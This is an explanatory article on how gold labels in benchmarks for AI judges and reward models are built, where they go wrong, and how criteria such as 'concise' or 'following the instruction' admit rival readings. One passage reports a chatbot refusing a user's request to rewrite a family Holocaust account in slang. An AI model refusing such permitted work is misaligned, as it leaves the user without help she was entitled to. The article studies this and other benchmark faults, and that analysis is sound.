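# Label validity and ambiguity in benchmarks for criterion-following AI judges

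## What is a gold label in a benchmark for criterion-following judges?

In AI research, a judge is a language model or reward model that scores or compares the answers other models write. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. To check the judges, researchers build benchmarks, which are collections of answers with the correct verdicts already recorded. Each recorded verdict is a gold label, and a judge's score is how often its verdicts match the gold labels.

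A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Developers copy a language model and train the copy on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The copy learns to score any answer, giving higher scores to answers that people would probably like better. A training algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher scores. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first: e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%.

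These pairs record which answer won but seldom why. A reward model trained on them learns a single unstated preference, which can be right for one job and wrong for another. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. Each would normally need its own preference data and training run. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that the top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while the top answer on a mathematics forum tends to be the correct one. Both groups propose giving the judge a written standard along with the answers. Papers call this standard a principle, a rubric or a constraint; "criterion" covers all of them here.

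### What an item holds

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to keep bread from going stale. Answer A says, in one sentence, to freeze what you won't eat within two days and toast the slices from frozen. Answer B gives the same advice and adds that bread hardens faster in the fridge than on the counter, that a paper bag keeps the crust crisp, and that a few minutes in a hot oven revives a stale loaf. The gold label for this same pair of answers is A if the criterion is "be concise" and B if it is "be thorough".

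The label belongs to the whole combination of prompt, criterion and answers, and these four parts make up one item. Items in LLMBar, an early benchmark, have a simpler form. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, write each one as (I, O₁, O₂, p): an instruction, two outputs, and a label p that is either 1 or 2. The criterion is always whether the output follows the instruction, so the notation leaves it out. RABench, the benchmark in *RewardAnything*, has to include the criterion, so each item begins with a principle, followed by a prompt and a list of answers for the judge to score.

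In other items, the judge decides whether a single answer meets a criterion, picks the best of four answers, or ranks a full set of answers. One ranking of several answers contains many pairs, and RABench's 1,002 rankings amount to 31,806 pairs.

For pairs, the score is usually accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. Random guessing scores 50%. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule in their own benchmark, PrincipleBench, which has 487 items. They show each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the judge picks the gold answer both times. Under that rule, guessing independently each time scores 25%, and always picking the first answer scores 0%.

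A judge's score measures its agreement with the labels, so it reflects correctness only as far as the labels are correct. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, five of them mislabeled. A judge that applies every criterion perfectly scores 95. Another judge that agrees with all five wrong labels and makes two mistakes on other items scores 98 and ranks higher.

Gold labels can be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a question about business etiquette in Japan whose gold answer claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The rejected answer discusses only hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. A judge that notices the strange claim and picks the rejected answer is marked wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with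 8,552 pairs in its test split. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labels as wrong, but only 38 of these still counted as errors when models from three different companies all had to agree, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on who decides that a label is wrong.

### Where the label comes from

Gold labels have four sources. The first is people, who check the answers against the criterion. For PrincipleBench, three annotators judged each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept only the verdicts on which all three agreed. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge each answer separately, while an inspector made spot checks and resolved their disagreements.

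A panel of models is a cheaper source of gold labels. For RABench, four language models scored and ranked the answers, an algorithm found the ordering that most of them supported, and two people then checked the result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gold label is the majority vote of three models stronger than the judges under test.

A program can check whether an answer meets a mechanical criterion, for example by running code against tests or counting how often a required word appears. Each item in RewardBench 2's PreciseIF set has one answer that passes such a check and three that fail.

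The last source of gold labels is construction, in which a benchmark's makers deliberately make one answer worse, as in most of LLMBar. In the easier chat items of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, the winning answer comes from GPT-4o and the losing one is the same text with factual errors inserted. Nobody then has to judge which answer is worse, provided that the changes lowered the answer's quality and the original was sound.

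Many benchmarks mix these sources, so a term like "human-verified" covers very different amounts of human work. It may mean that a person wrote the verdict from scratch, or that a person approved a verdict four models had already reached, which is easier to do carelessly.

### Wrong, unsettled or guessable

Researchers often talk about "label noise" as if it were one thing, though at least three different faults hide under the name.

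The simplest problem is a label error, where the gold label contradicts the criterion as written. The bread item would have a label error if its criterion were "be concise" and its label were B. Correcting the label fixes the problem.

An underdetermined item has no correct label to restore, because the criterion as written does not settle which verdict is right. Land and Bikel give a clear example from the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where the task is to say whether a certain function is even, odd or neither. Both answers use the same test and correctly conclude that the function is even, yet one is labeled as better. Of 108 models that judged the pair, 100 called it a tie.

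Underdetermination also arises when an item has several criteria. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts such cases into three kinds: consensus, when at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it; conflict, when two principles favour different answers; and indifference, when no principle favours either answer. Only consensus fixes the label. If the bread item had both criteria, "be concise" and "be thorough", with no indication of which matters more, it would be a conflict. An annotator could still choose A or B, but the choice would come from the annotator's own priorities. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can agree with a human evaluator even when the rubric leaves the winner open. Such agreement suggests that the judge and annotator have similar preferences, but it is not evidence that the judge followed the criteria.

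In the remaining case, every label is right but the test is still bad, because the judge can guess the label without applying the criterion. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items like the bread one, all with the criterion "be thorough", and the longer answer deserves to win every time. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100%. Length is a confound here, meaning a feature that predicts the gold label without being part of the criterion. If the benchmark also includes a copy of each item with the criterion "be concise", where the shorter answer wins, the same judge's score drops to 50%.

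Judges' verdicts sometimes depend little on the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, worked with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. They trained small classifiers on the rubric text alone, without the answers, and these predicted the verdicts of a judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model) better than chance. They then kept the answers fixed and reversed the criterion in a sample drawn from 1,000 conversations. The judge's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

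The classifiers predicted the judge's verdicts, not gold labels, so the experiment does not show that HealthBench's labels are guessable. A reversed criterion also does not always call for a reversed verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "names the correct dose" and "names an incorrect dose". Still, such cases alone are unlikely to explain flip rates this low. A judge like this could score well on a benchmark full of confounds, and the score would not show that its verdicts barely change when the criterion does.

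Contamination is the presence of benchmark prompts, answers or labels in a judge's training data. It makes the score unreliable even when every label is correct and every criterion is clear, because the judge may be recalling the verdict. Wrong labels can help detect it. A judge that reasons its way to verdicts should tend to disagree with them, so one that keeps agreeing may be contaminated. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong, against 38% for comparable models. They treat this as a reason to inspect the training data and not as proof of contamination, since a model tuned heavily towards the benchmark could show the same pattern without having seen the items.

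### Why criteria are harder to label than sums

An arithmetic benchmark can have all of these faults too. Criteria add a further difficulty because, unlike the plus sign in 17 + 25, they have to be interpreted before they can be applied. Suppose the bread item had a third answer, "Freeze it." "Be concise" has two ordinary readings: using the fewest words, or wasting no words while still telling the person what they need to know. On the first reading, "Freeze it" is better than answer A. On the second, it probably isn't, because it leaves out when to freeze the bread and how to eat it afterwards.

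Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly it applies, and how much it weighs against other principles. Whoever writes a label settles these questions, but a bare "A is better" doesn't record how.

An answer's gold label can depend on how the criterion is read. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied the criterion "this answer contains a hallucination" (a made-up or false statement) on questions that come with a short reference answer. On one reading, an answer fails if it makes any claim the reference does not support. On the other, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. If the question is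 who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare", the answer "Shakespeare, around 1600" is a hallucination on the first reading but not on the second.

People labeled 900 question–answer pairs using the second reading, and their labels were compared with the verdicts of seven model judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, rewriting the judge's prompt from the first reading to the second brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. Judges using the first reading had been losing points on correct answers, and a benchmark whose labels followed that reading without this being stated would give lower scores to judges that correctly used the second. Two annotators who both used the second reading agreed strongly on the 300 pairs they shared, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect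 agreement. Spelling out the criterion removes part of the disagreement, at least for a criterion as factual as this one.

Style is harder to define precisely. Wen and colleagues removed instructions with ambiguous constraints before labelling, but judges still did worse on constraints about style or fitting a situation than on those about numbers and format. The judges must be responsible for some of that gap, since people who took no part in the labelling agreed much more closely with the gold labels on the same constraints. But a judge's score alone doesn't show whether it misunderstood an instruction like "write warmly" or just interpreted it differently.

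A rough comparison across benchmarks is consistent with this. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on about 21,000 items and flagged the items whose gold label the stronger models tended to reject. They flagged under 1% of the multiple-choice questions from two mathematics sets and between 1% and 3% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. In PreciseIF, where a program had checked every answer against an explicit instruction, they flagged 21%, though that is only 23 of 112 items.

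The models in that experiment had to choose the better answer overall, weighing accuracy and helpfulness along with the instruction, while the program had checked a single constraint, so the 21% is not the share of labels that contradict their criterion. Land and Bikel describe flagged items in which the winning answer meets the constraint to the letter but the losing answer does more of what the user evidently wanted. Such a label is correct if the criterion is the constraint as written, but wrong if the criterion is to follow the instruction as the user meant it, which the program had no way to check.

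## How were LLMBar's gold labels made, and how well were they checked?

Before LLMBar, most benchmarks for judges took their gold labels from crowdworkers, who chose the answer they preferred from randomly sampled pairs. Zeng and colleagues, who released LLMBar in October 2023, objected that many of these labels reflected personal taste. Annotators agreed on 66% of pairs in AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, and on 63% in MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, while choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

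One AlpacaFarm item asks for a single yes-or-no question. The first answer asks whether you had lunch today, the second asks whether you attended the meeting, and the first is labelled better. Both answers follow the instruction, so the item is underdetermined, and a judge that picks the second is marked wrong without having made a mistake.

LLMBar replaces overall preference with one criterion, instruction following, which means reading an instruction correctly and meeting the requirements it states. When neither answer won on this criterion, the authors rewrote the pair or discarded it. The final benchmark has 419 pairs in five subsets. The last four subsets in the table make up the adversarial set, 319 pairs in which the losing answer often looks better than the winner.

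| Subset | Items | Where the losing answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | An existing preference dataset |
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, when asked for an answer that looks right but doesn't help |
| Manual | 46 | The authors, who built these pairs by hand |

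### Making a bad answer

LLMBar's natural items began as pairs from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a collection drawn from 15 preference datasets, but many were later edited. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for the inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." The first answer negated the sentence. The second, which the original label favoured, swapped the nouns so that trees covered the snow. LLMBar changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, which neither answer supplied, then replaced the second answer with "Covered with snow were the trees" and kept it as the winner.

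For the Neighbor subset, a program starts with an instruction I and searches the same dataset for a similar one, I′:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over every I″ in the dataset with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, and ε is a cutoff. The program picks the instruction most similar to I whose similarity is still below ε. Without the cutoff, it would tend to return a paraphrase of I, and a good answer to the paraphrase would also be a good answer to I.

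A fairly weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, then answers I. The dataset already contains an answer to I′, written by a stronger model or a person. The weak model's answer is labeled the winner because it responds to the right question. No one has compared the two answers at this point, so the label assumes that the weak model answered I correctly.

That assumption failed for an item with the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The program found a similar instruction that asked how to calculate a cube's surface area, and the answer to that instruction gives the formula 6s² without applying it to a side of 4. LLaMA-7B answered the original instruction with 144, but the correct figure is 6 × 4² = 96. The authors corrected 144 to 96. The released item labels "96" as better than the formula, which is fair because the user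 gave a side length and wanted a number.

GPTInst works in much the same way, except that GPT-4 writes the second instruction. GPT-4 is prompted to write an instruction whose correct answer resembles a correct answer to the original without being one. For a question about how to start an interesting conversation with a stranger, it wrote a question about how to end one politely. ChatGPT answers the new instruction, and its answer becomes the loser. When ChatGPT was used to write the instructions too, it failed almost every time.

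For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote the bad answers directly, but most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong. Asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, it described the number 4 as playing hide and seek in the fraction. Zeng and colleagues warn that judges based on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on this subset because GPT-4 wrote the bad answers.

The Manual items follow the same idea. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The winning answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum. The losing answer is a long paragraph on the region's location, language and independence movement that never mentions the referendum.

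### What the filter lets through

The authors wanted hard items, so they filtered the adversarial candidates before checking them by hand:

1. Four judges from AlpacaFarm, all based on ChatGPT, compare the two answers.
2. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, which gives eight verdicts.
3. If most of the verdicts match the expected label, the candidate is too easy and the authors drop it. With eight verdicts, this means five or more, so a 4–4 split survives.
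4. The authors read the surviving candidates and correct or discard the faulty ones.

With a plain prompt, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 79% on the natural items and 32% on the finished adversarial set, well below chance.

ChatGPT can disagree with a label because ChatGPT is wrong or because the label is wrong, and the filter keeps the candidate in both cases. The cube item passed the filter while its winning answer was still 144, which is incorrect, so a judge could reasonably have preferred the correct formula.

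To illustrate how large the effect can be with made-up but plausible numbers, suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 5% of them are mislabeled, and a single judge picks the better answer 80% of the time. The filter keeps the candidates on which the judge disagrees with the label.

| | Candidates | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 950 | 190 (judge wrong) |
| Wrong label | 50 | 40 (judge right) |
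| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Of the 230 survivors, 40 are mislabeled, or about 17%. The filter has more than tripled the error rate without changing a single label. In general, if e is the share of candidates with wrong labels and q is the judge's accuracy, the share of survivors with wrong labels is

eq / (eq + (1 − e)(1 − q))

If the judge is more accurate, with q at 90%, the share rises to 32%. With q at 50%, the filter has no effect on the error rate, and below 50% it lowers the rate. ChatGPT's accuracy on the unfiltered candidates is unknown. The assumed 80% is close to its score on the natural items, but it may have done worse on candidates designed to mislead it.

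LLMBar's filter used eight verdicts, but the calculation treats them as one, as if all eight were always right or wrong together. If they were independent and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would seldom be wrong, so a correctly labeled candidate would pass the filter about 6% of the time and a mislabeled one about 99% of the time. Nearly half of the candidates that passed would then have wrong labels. The four judges shared an underlying model and probably made many of the same mistakes, so under these assumptions the true share of wrong labels would fall between 17% (verdicts always right or wrong together) and 48% (independent verdicts).

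Filtering also raises the share of underdetermined pairs. When neither answer is better, a judge's verdict is close to random, so the pair passes a single-judge filter about half the time, compared with 20% for a sound pair. This matters for GPTOut, where many of the GPT-4 answers that were supposed to be bad were correct.

The quality of the labels therefore depends on the manual check. If 17% of the items were mislabeled beforehand, correcting nine in ten errors would leave fewer than 2% mislabeled, and correcting half would leave almost 9%. Zeng and colleagues say that they examined every item, but they don't report how many candidates they corrected or discarded, which would have given some idea of how many errors there were to find.

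### Items that got past the check

Most of the items printed in the paper hold up. A few are arguable, even though the authors presumably chose them as good examples.

One GPTOut instruction is "Make up a nickname for me." The answer labeled worse offers the nickname "Nickname", while the one labeled better offers none and first asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves. Zeng and colleagues defend the label by arguing that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname, and they are probably right about which answer is more helpful. But under the rules they wrote for judges, carrying out the instruction comes before helpfulness, and an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. A clarifying question contains less, so a judge that applied those rules strictly could choose "Nickname" and be marked wrong.

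The instruction in another item is to write a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The output labeled better lists the numbers and describes them as counted in ascending order. The output labeled worse describes the sequence as starting with the smallest number and ending with the largest, and it's hard to see which requirement it breaks.

A GPTInst item asks what "smaller fish to fry" means. The winning answer takes the phrase as written and interprets it as doing the small tasks first. The losing answer explains the common idiom, "bigger fish to fry". If the user misremembered the idiom, the losing answer is the useful one. The label is right only if following an instruction means following its exact words, whereas the nickname label is right only under a looser reading.

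It is also unclear whether an output must be correct to count as following an instruction. The cube answer was corrected because 144 was wrong, and the LLMBar paper calls the winning outputs correct as well as faithful. But the paper ends by listing factual correctness among the important qualities that LLMBar does not focus on.

GPTOut also stands out in the scores. The best prompt overall gave GPT-4 general rules and had it write its own checking questions and reference answer before judging. Compared with a plain prompt, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 85% on Neighbor, from 77% to 90% on GPTInst and from 75% to 84% on Manual. On GPTOut, accuracy fell from 77% to 72%, a drop of about two items out of 47 that could easily be chance. Arguable labels would explain the lack of improvement, but correctly labelled but difficult items could too.

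Zeng and colleagues also built a few sets, separate from the 419 items, in which the labels depend much less on anyone's judgement. For the 89 items of the Constraint set, they paired a weak answer with a better-looking one. A program then searched for a rule that the weak answer happened to meet and the other broke, such as having exactly 23 words or not containing the letter f. They added this rule to the instruction and stated that it took priority over the quality of the response. This statement resolves the conflict between an instruction's literal wording and its intent seen in PreciseIF.

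Two other sets share the same addition problems and the same pairs of answers, one worked in base 9 and the other in base 10. Only the instruction and the label differ. With just the general rules in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 64% when the instruction called for base 10 and 21% when it called for base 9. Arithmetic decides the label in both sets, so the labels are a much less plausible explanation for the 21% score than for a low score on GPTOut.

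### The 94% agreement test

Zeng and colleagues checked the finished benchmark on 80 randomly drawn items. For each item, two of the paper's authors chose the answer that better followed the instruction. Neither had curated the items, because the curators already knew the labels. The two made the same choice on 18 of the 20 natural items and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, or 75 of 80 (94%) overall.

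With only 80 items, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is 86% to 97% overall and 70% to 97% for the natural items alone. The lower end for the natural items is not far above AlpacaFarm's 66%. The paper gives no figures for the separate adversarial subsets. A random sample of 80 would include only about nine GPTOut items, too few to tell whether that subset is worse than the others.

The more serious limitation is that the 94% measures how often the two authors agreed with each other, not with the gold labels. If the cube item had gone into the benchmark with 144 as its winning answer, two careful annotators would probably both have chosen the formula, and the test would have counted this as an agreement. A clear label error therefore doesn't lower the score, and the filter concentrates label errors.

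When the two authors chose different answers, one of them must have contradicted the gold label, so on average they matched the labels on at most 77.5 of the 80 items, or 97%. The agreement rate sets no useful lower limit on that average. Comparing both sets of choices with the labels would have given the actual average without any new annotation.

The test is better at finding underdetermined items, but it finds only about half of them, because the annotators had to choose one answer and two people choosing at random agree half the time. If the annotators always agreed on the clear items and guessed on the rest, five disagreements would suggest about ten underdetermined items out of 80.

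The two annotators were co-authors, so they had probably talked about what counts as following an instruction. Outsiders might have split over the nickname item. The annotators also knew how the adversarial set works, which could have led both to lean towards the plainer answer on doubtful items, though nothing suggests they did so on purpose.

Still, two people who hadn't curated the items or seen the labels reached the same verdict on nearly all of them, which would be very unlikely if the pairs were as unclear as the lunch item. Their agreement shows that people who share the authors' understanding of the criterion can apply it consistently to these items.

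The criterion alone may not have raised agreement from 63% or 66% to 94%. Zeng and colleagues also removed the pairs on which they saw no objective winner and used expert annotators instead of crowdworkers, and any of these changes could account for part of the rise. They compare the best GPT-4 judge's 83% on the adversarial set with the human figure of 95%, but the first number is agreement with the labels and the second is agreement between two people. The gap may well be real, since GPT-4 was some way behind, but the comparison doesn't measure its size.

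### Later checks

Lambert and colleagues soon included all 419 LLMBar items in RewardBench, their benchmark for reward models. These make up most of the 456 items in its Chat-Hard section, and the other 37 come from MT-Bench. Any label errors left in LLMBar could therefore also affect reward models' scores.

No one appears to have published an item-by-item relabeling of LLMBar. The closest thing is the audit by Land and Bikel, who flagged 41 of the 412 Chat-Hard items they analyzed (10%). They don't count LLMBar items separately, but given Chat-Hard's makeup, at most 37 of the flagged items can come from MT-Bench. At least one does, the question about business etiquette in Japan, so between 4 and 40 come from LLMBar. If the flagged items were spread evenly across Chat-Hard, most would come from LLMBar.

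A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At that rate, about 33 of the 41 flagged LLMBar items would be mislabeled or subjective. The rate may be lower for LLMBar, because Land and Bikel found that their method can raise false alarms when weaker models guess and stronger ones settle on an attractive wrong answer, and LLMBar's losing answers were designed to be attractive. But in the original LLMBar experiments, the stronger judges chose those answers less often than the weaker ones did, so a label that mainly strong models reject is still worth rechecking.

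The method can also miss faults, because Land and Bikel left out items on which all the language models gave the same verdict, since these don't help separate strong models from weak ones. These included 27 items across the benchmarks on which every model rejected the gold label. At least one of them, a request to summarize the status of Earth, is in Chat-Hard. Land and Bikel have published the suspect items, so someone could now check the ones from LLMBar by hand.

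## When can careful readers disagree about what a criterion means?

Anyone who rechecks LLMBar's suspect items first has to decide how strictly to read "following the instruction", because the nickname and "smaller fish" labels depend on it. Two careful people could therefore reject different labels without either making a mistake.

An item is underdetermined when reasonable readings of its criterion lead to different verdicts on the particular answers being compared, so the same vague criterion can produce both sound and unsound items. In the bread example, "concise" could mean using the fewest words or wasting none. Answer A is more concise than B under either reading, and the two readings give different winners only when A is compared with "Freeze it."

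### Four sources of disagreement

Careful readers can disagree when a criterion uses a vague word, such as "clear", without specifying who the answer should be clear to. Suppose a user asks how compound interest works. One answer gives the formula and defines each symbol. The other shows £100 growing at 5% a year for three years, to £105, £110.25 and £115.76. A reader who is comfortable with algebra may find the formula clearer because it covers every case, while someone who isn't will prefer the worked example.

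Careful readers can also disagree about what "quality" means. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of scoring guidelines for the same school essays. Raters must ignore conventions such as spelling under the first set, while the second gives conventions their own score. A well-argued essay full of spelling mistakes could do well under the first and badly under the second.

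A verdict can still be wrong when the criterion is vague. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". The judge might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises 60 days to return electronics when the policy allows 30. That answer isn't factual on any reading of the criterion, so the judge is wrong.

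A second cause is a missing threshold. An annotator can decide which of two answers is more concise by comparing them, but needs a cutoff to decide whether a single answer is concise, and "be concise" doesn't specify one. If one annotator draws the line at 50 words and another at 80, they will disagree about every answer between those lengths and no others. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts over a five-point scale partly because people struggle to tell a "very concise" answer from a "concise" one. A yes-or-no verdict needs one cutoff instead of four, but annotators still have to agree on it.

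The scope of a criterion can also be unclear. Suppose the criterion is "no jargon" and a user asks how quickly her mortgage will amortise. She evidently knows the word "amortise", so avoiding it in the answer wouldn't help her. But if she plans to forward the answer to her father, avoiding it could help him. The criterion doesn't specify whose vocabulary counts, so careful readers could disagree about whether an answer that uses the word breaks the rule.

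Finally, informed people can disagree about a value. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis so that her friends will relate to it. The chatbot declines and suggests sharing the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, accepted the refusal on the grounds that the rewrite would go against the user's own interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected on the grounds that the text belonged to the user and she had a legitimate reason for changing it. People could easily disagree in the same way about whether the refusal was "respectful".

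Benchmark writers could end the other disputes by adding a few words to the criteria, such as "clear to someone who dislikes algebra", "under 60 words" or "except for terms the user has used". They could also add "never put accounts of atrocities into slang", but people who disagree with that rule would then object to the criterion instead of the label.

### How much annotators decide for themselves

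*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* calls the freedom to decide which answer is better "discretion", a term borrowed from law. A courtroom judge has discretion when the statute doesn't determine the outcome. Courts limit that freedom through published reasons, precedent and appeals, whereas an annotator usually only selects an answer.

The study measured discretion on the test sets of two human-preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. It used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which of two answers fitted it better, or that neither did. Its judgments under different principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

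When the principles agree, an annotator has no discretion, so the study measures how often annotators still choose the other answer and calls this share "arbitrariness".

When two principles conflict, the annotator's choice shows which one they put first. The study uses these choices across all pairs of principles to compute a ranking, much as chess ratings are computed from match results. It then compares two annotators by the share of principle pairs they rank in opposite orders, from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones.

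| Annotator | Chose against agreed principles (HH / PKU) | Principle pairs ranked differently from people (HH / PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% / 14% | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the same data | 22% / 14% | 14% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 8% | 53% / 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% / 7% | 37% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1% / 1% | 35% / 25% |

The human annotators of HH-RLHF tended to rank rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty first and being helpful near the bottom, which makes sense for data about harmlessness. The reward model trained on their choices came closest to their ranking.

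The 29% is not an error rate, because the HH-RLHF annotators never saw these 21 principles. Anthropic, which collected the data, let them use their own sense of what was harmful, and they may have had good reasons that aren't on the list.

The agreed verdicts also come from GPT-4o's reading of each principle. GPT-4o almost never contradicts them when it acts as an annotator, because it is being compared with itself. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicts them in 9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 16%, but these rates don't establish whose reading is better. The paper concedes that deciding whether an answer fits even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion. Its method assumes each principle has a single correct reading, so it can't measure how often readers disagree about what a principle means.

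### Different judges, same text

To find out when careful readers disagree about a criterion, several of them have to apply it to the same answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write user requests that put the two values in tension. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the whole Spec and judged whether an answer complied with it, violated it or was ambiguous.

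Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48% as violations or ambiguous, o3 flagged 36% and Gemini 37%. Claude agreed with o3 on 68% of answers and with Gemini on 72%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 77%. These agreement rates imply that all three reached the same verdict, flagged or not flagged, on only about 58% of the answers. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no violation because everything in the curriculum was true, but Claude found one because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum unreliable. They disagreed about whether a requirement to be factual covers omissions.

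In another case, a user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm and got a simplified teaching example. This time Claude was the lenient judge, while o3 treated the example as financial advice and flagged it for lacking a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three judges was consistently strict or lenient, so adjusting for a harsh judge wouldn't remove the disagreement.

How the judges' verdicts are combined has a large effect. Among the requests that divided the models most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models' answers broke the Spec on 9.7% of requests by the judges' majority vote, and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer.

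These requests were written to be difficult, so ordinary benchmark items should produce less disagreement. Some of the disagreement comes from conflicts between the Spec's principles rather than from what any one principle means. Zhang and colleagues say they checked the disagreements and found that most came from differences of interpretation rather than oversights, but they don't give a count.

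He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the single-criterion case. They rewrote principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as 56 separate rules. Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, then judged whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that the response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. Even on freedom of thought and religion, one of the least disputed rules, they disagreed in 21% of conversations.

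Most of these conversations probably had nothing to do with equality. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula doesn't recognise a right to equality, so a literal reader fails it, while a reader who thinks the rule applies only when equality is at stake passes it. Anthropic's original principles mostly avoid this problem, because a judge uses them to choose whichever of two replies does more to support some value. Turning them into requirements for a single reply left it unclear when each one applies and how much support is enough to pass. The 20 out of 56 is therefore weak evidence about how the constitution works in its original form, but it shows how much a change of format can matter. Some of the splits were probably also mistakes, as these are fairly small models.

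He and colleagues tested whether the principles courts use to interpret statutes would help with such disagreements. They used these principles to write 12 instructions on how to interpret a rule. "Narrow" means applying the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose, and "broad" means choosing the reading that best serves the rule's purpose.

They measured disagreement by entropy:

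H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. Entropy is 0 when the five judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split 4–1 and 0.97 when they split 3–2. For a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, average entropy was 0.59 with no instruction, 0.47 with "Narrow" and 0.40 with "Broad". For the equality rule, it was 0.81 with no instruction. "Narrow" and "Broad" barely lowered it, but another instruction reduced it to 0.55.

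The "Narrow" and "Broad" methods often lead to opposite verdicts, yet both made the judges agree more about assumptions. A benchmark could use either one to get more consistent labels, but that consistency wouldn't show which reading the rule's author had in mind.

### Fixing one reading in advance

Wang and colleagues dealt with missing thresholds by removing doubtful cases from their reward model's training data. They had DeepSeek V3 read people's written comments on answers, extract the principles behind the comments, and mark each principle as fulfilled, not fulfilled or partially fulfilled. They then dropped the 13.8% marked "partially", reasoning that the word could mean anything from 10% to 90% and that "slightly" or "moderately" would be no more exact.

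The labels that remain are easier to trust, but a benchmark cleaned this way can't test where a judge draws the line. In the earlier example, the annotators' cutoffs for "concise" were 50 and 80 words. If a benchmark leaves out every answer between those lengths, judges with cutoffs of 55 and 75 words get the same score. That is fair, since no one has shown which cutoff is right, but it also means that a perfect score is evidence only about the clear cases.

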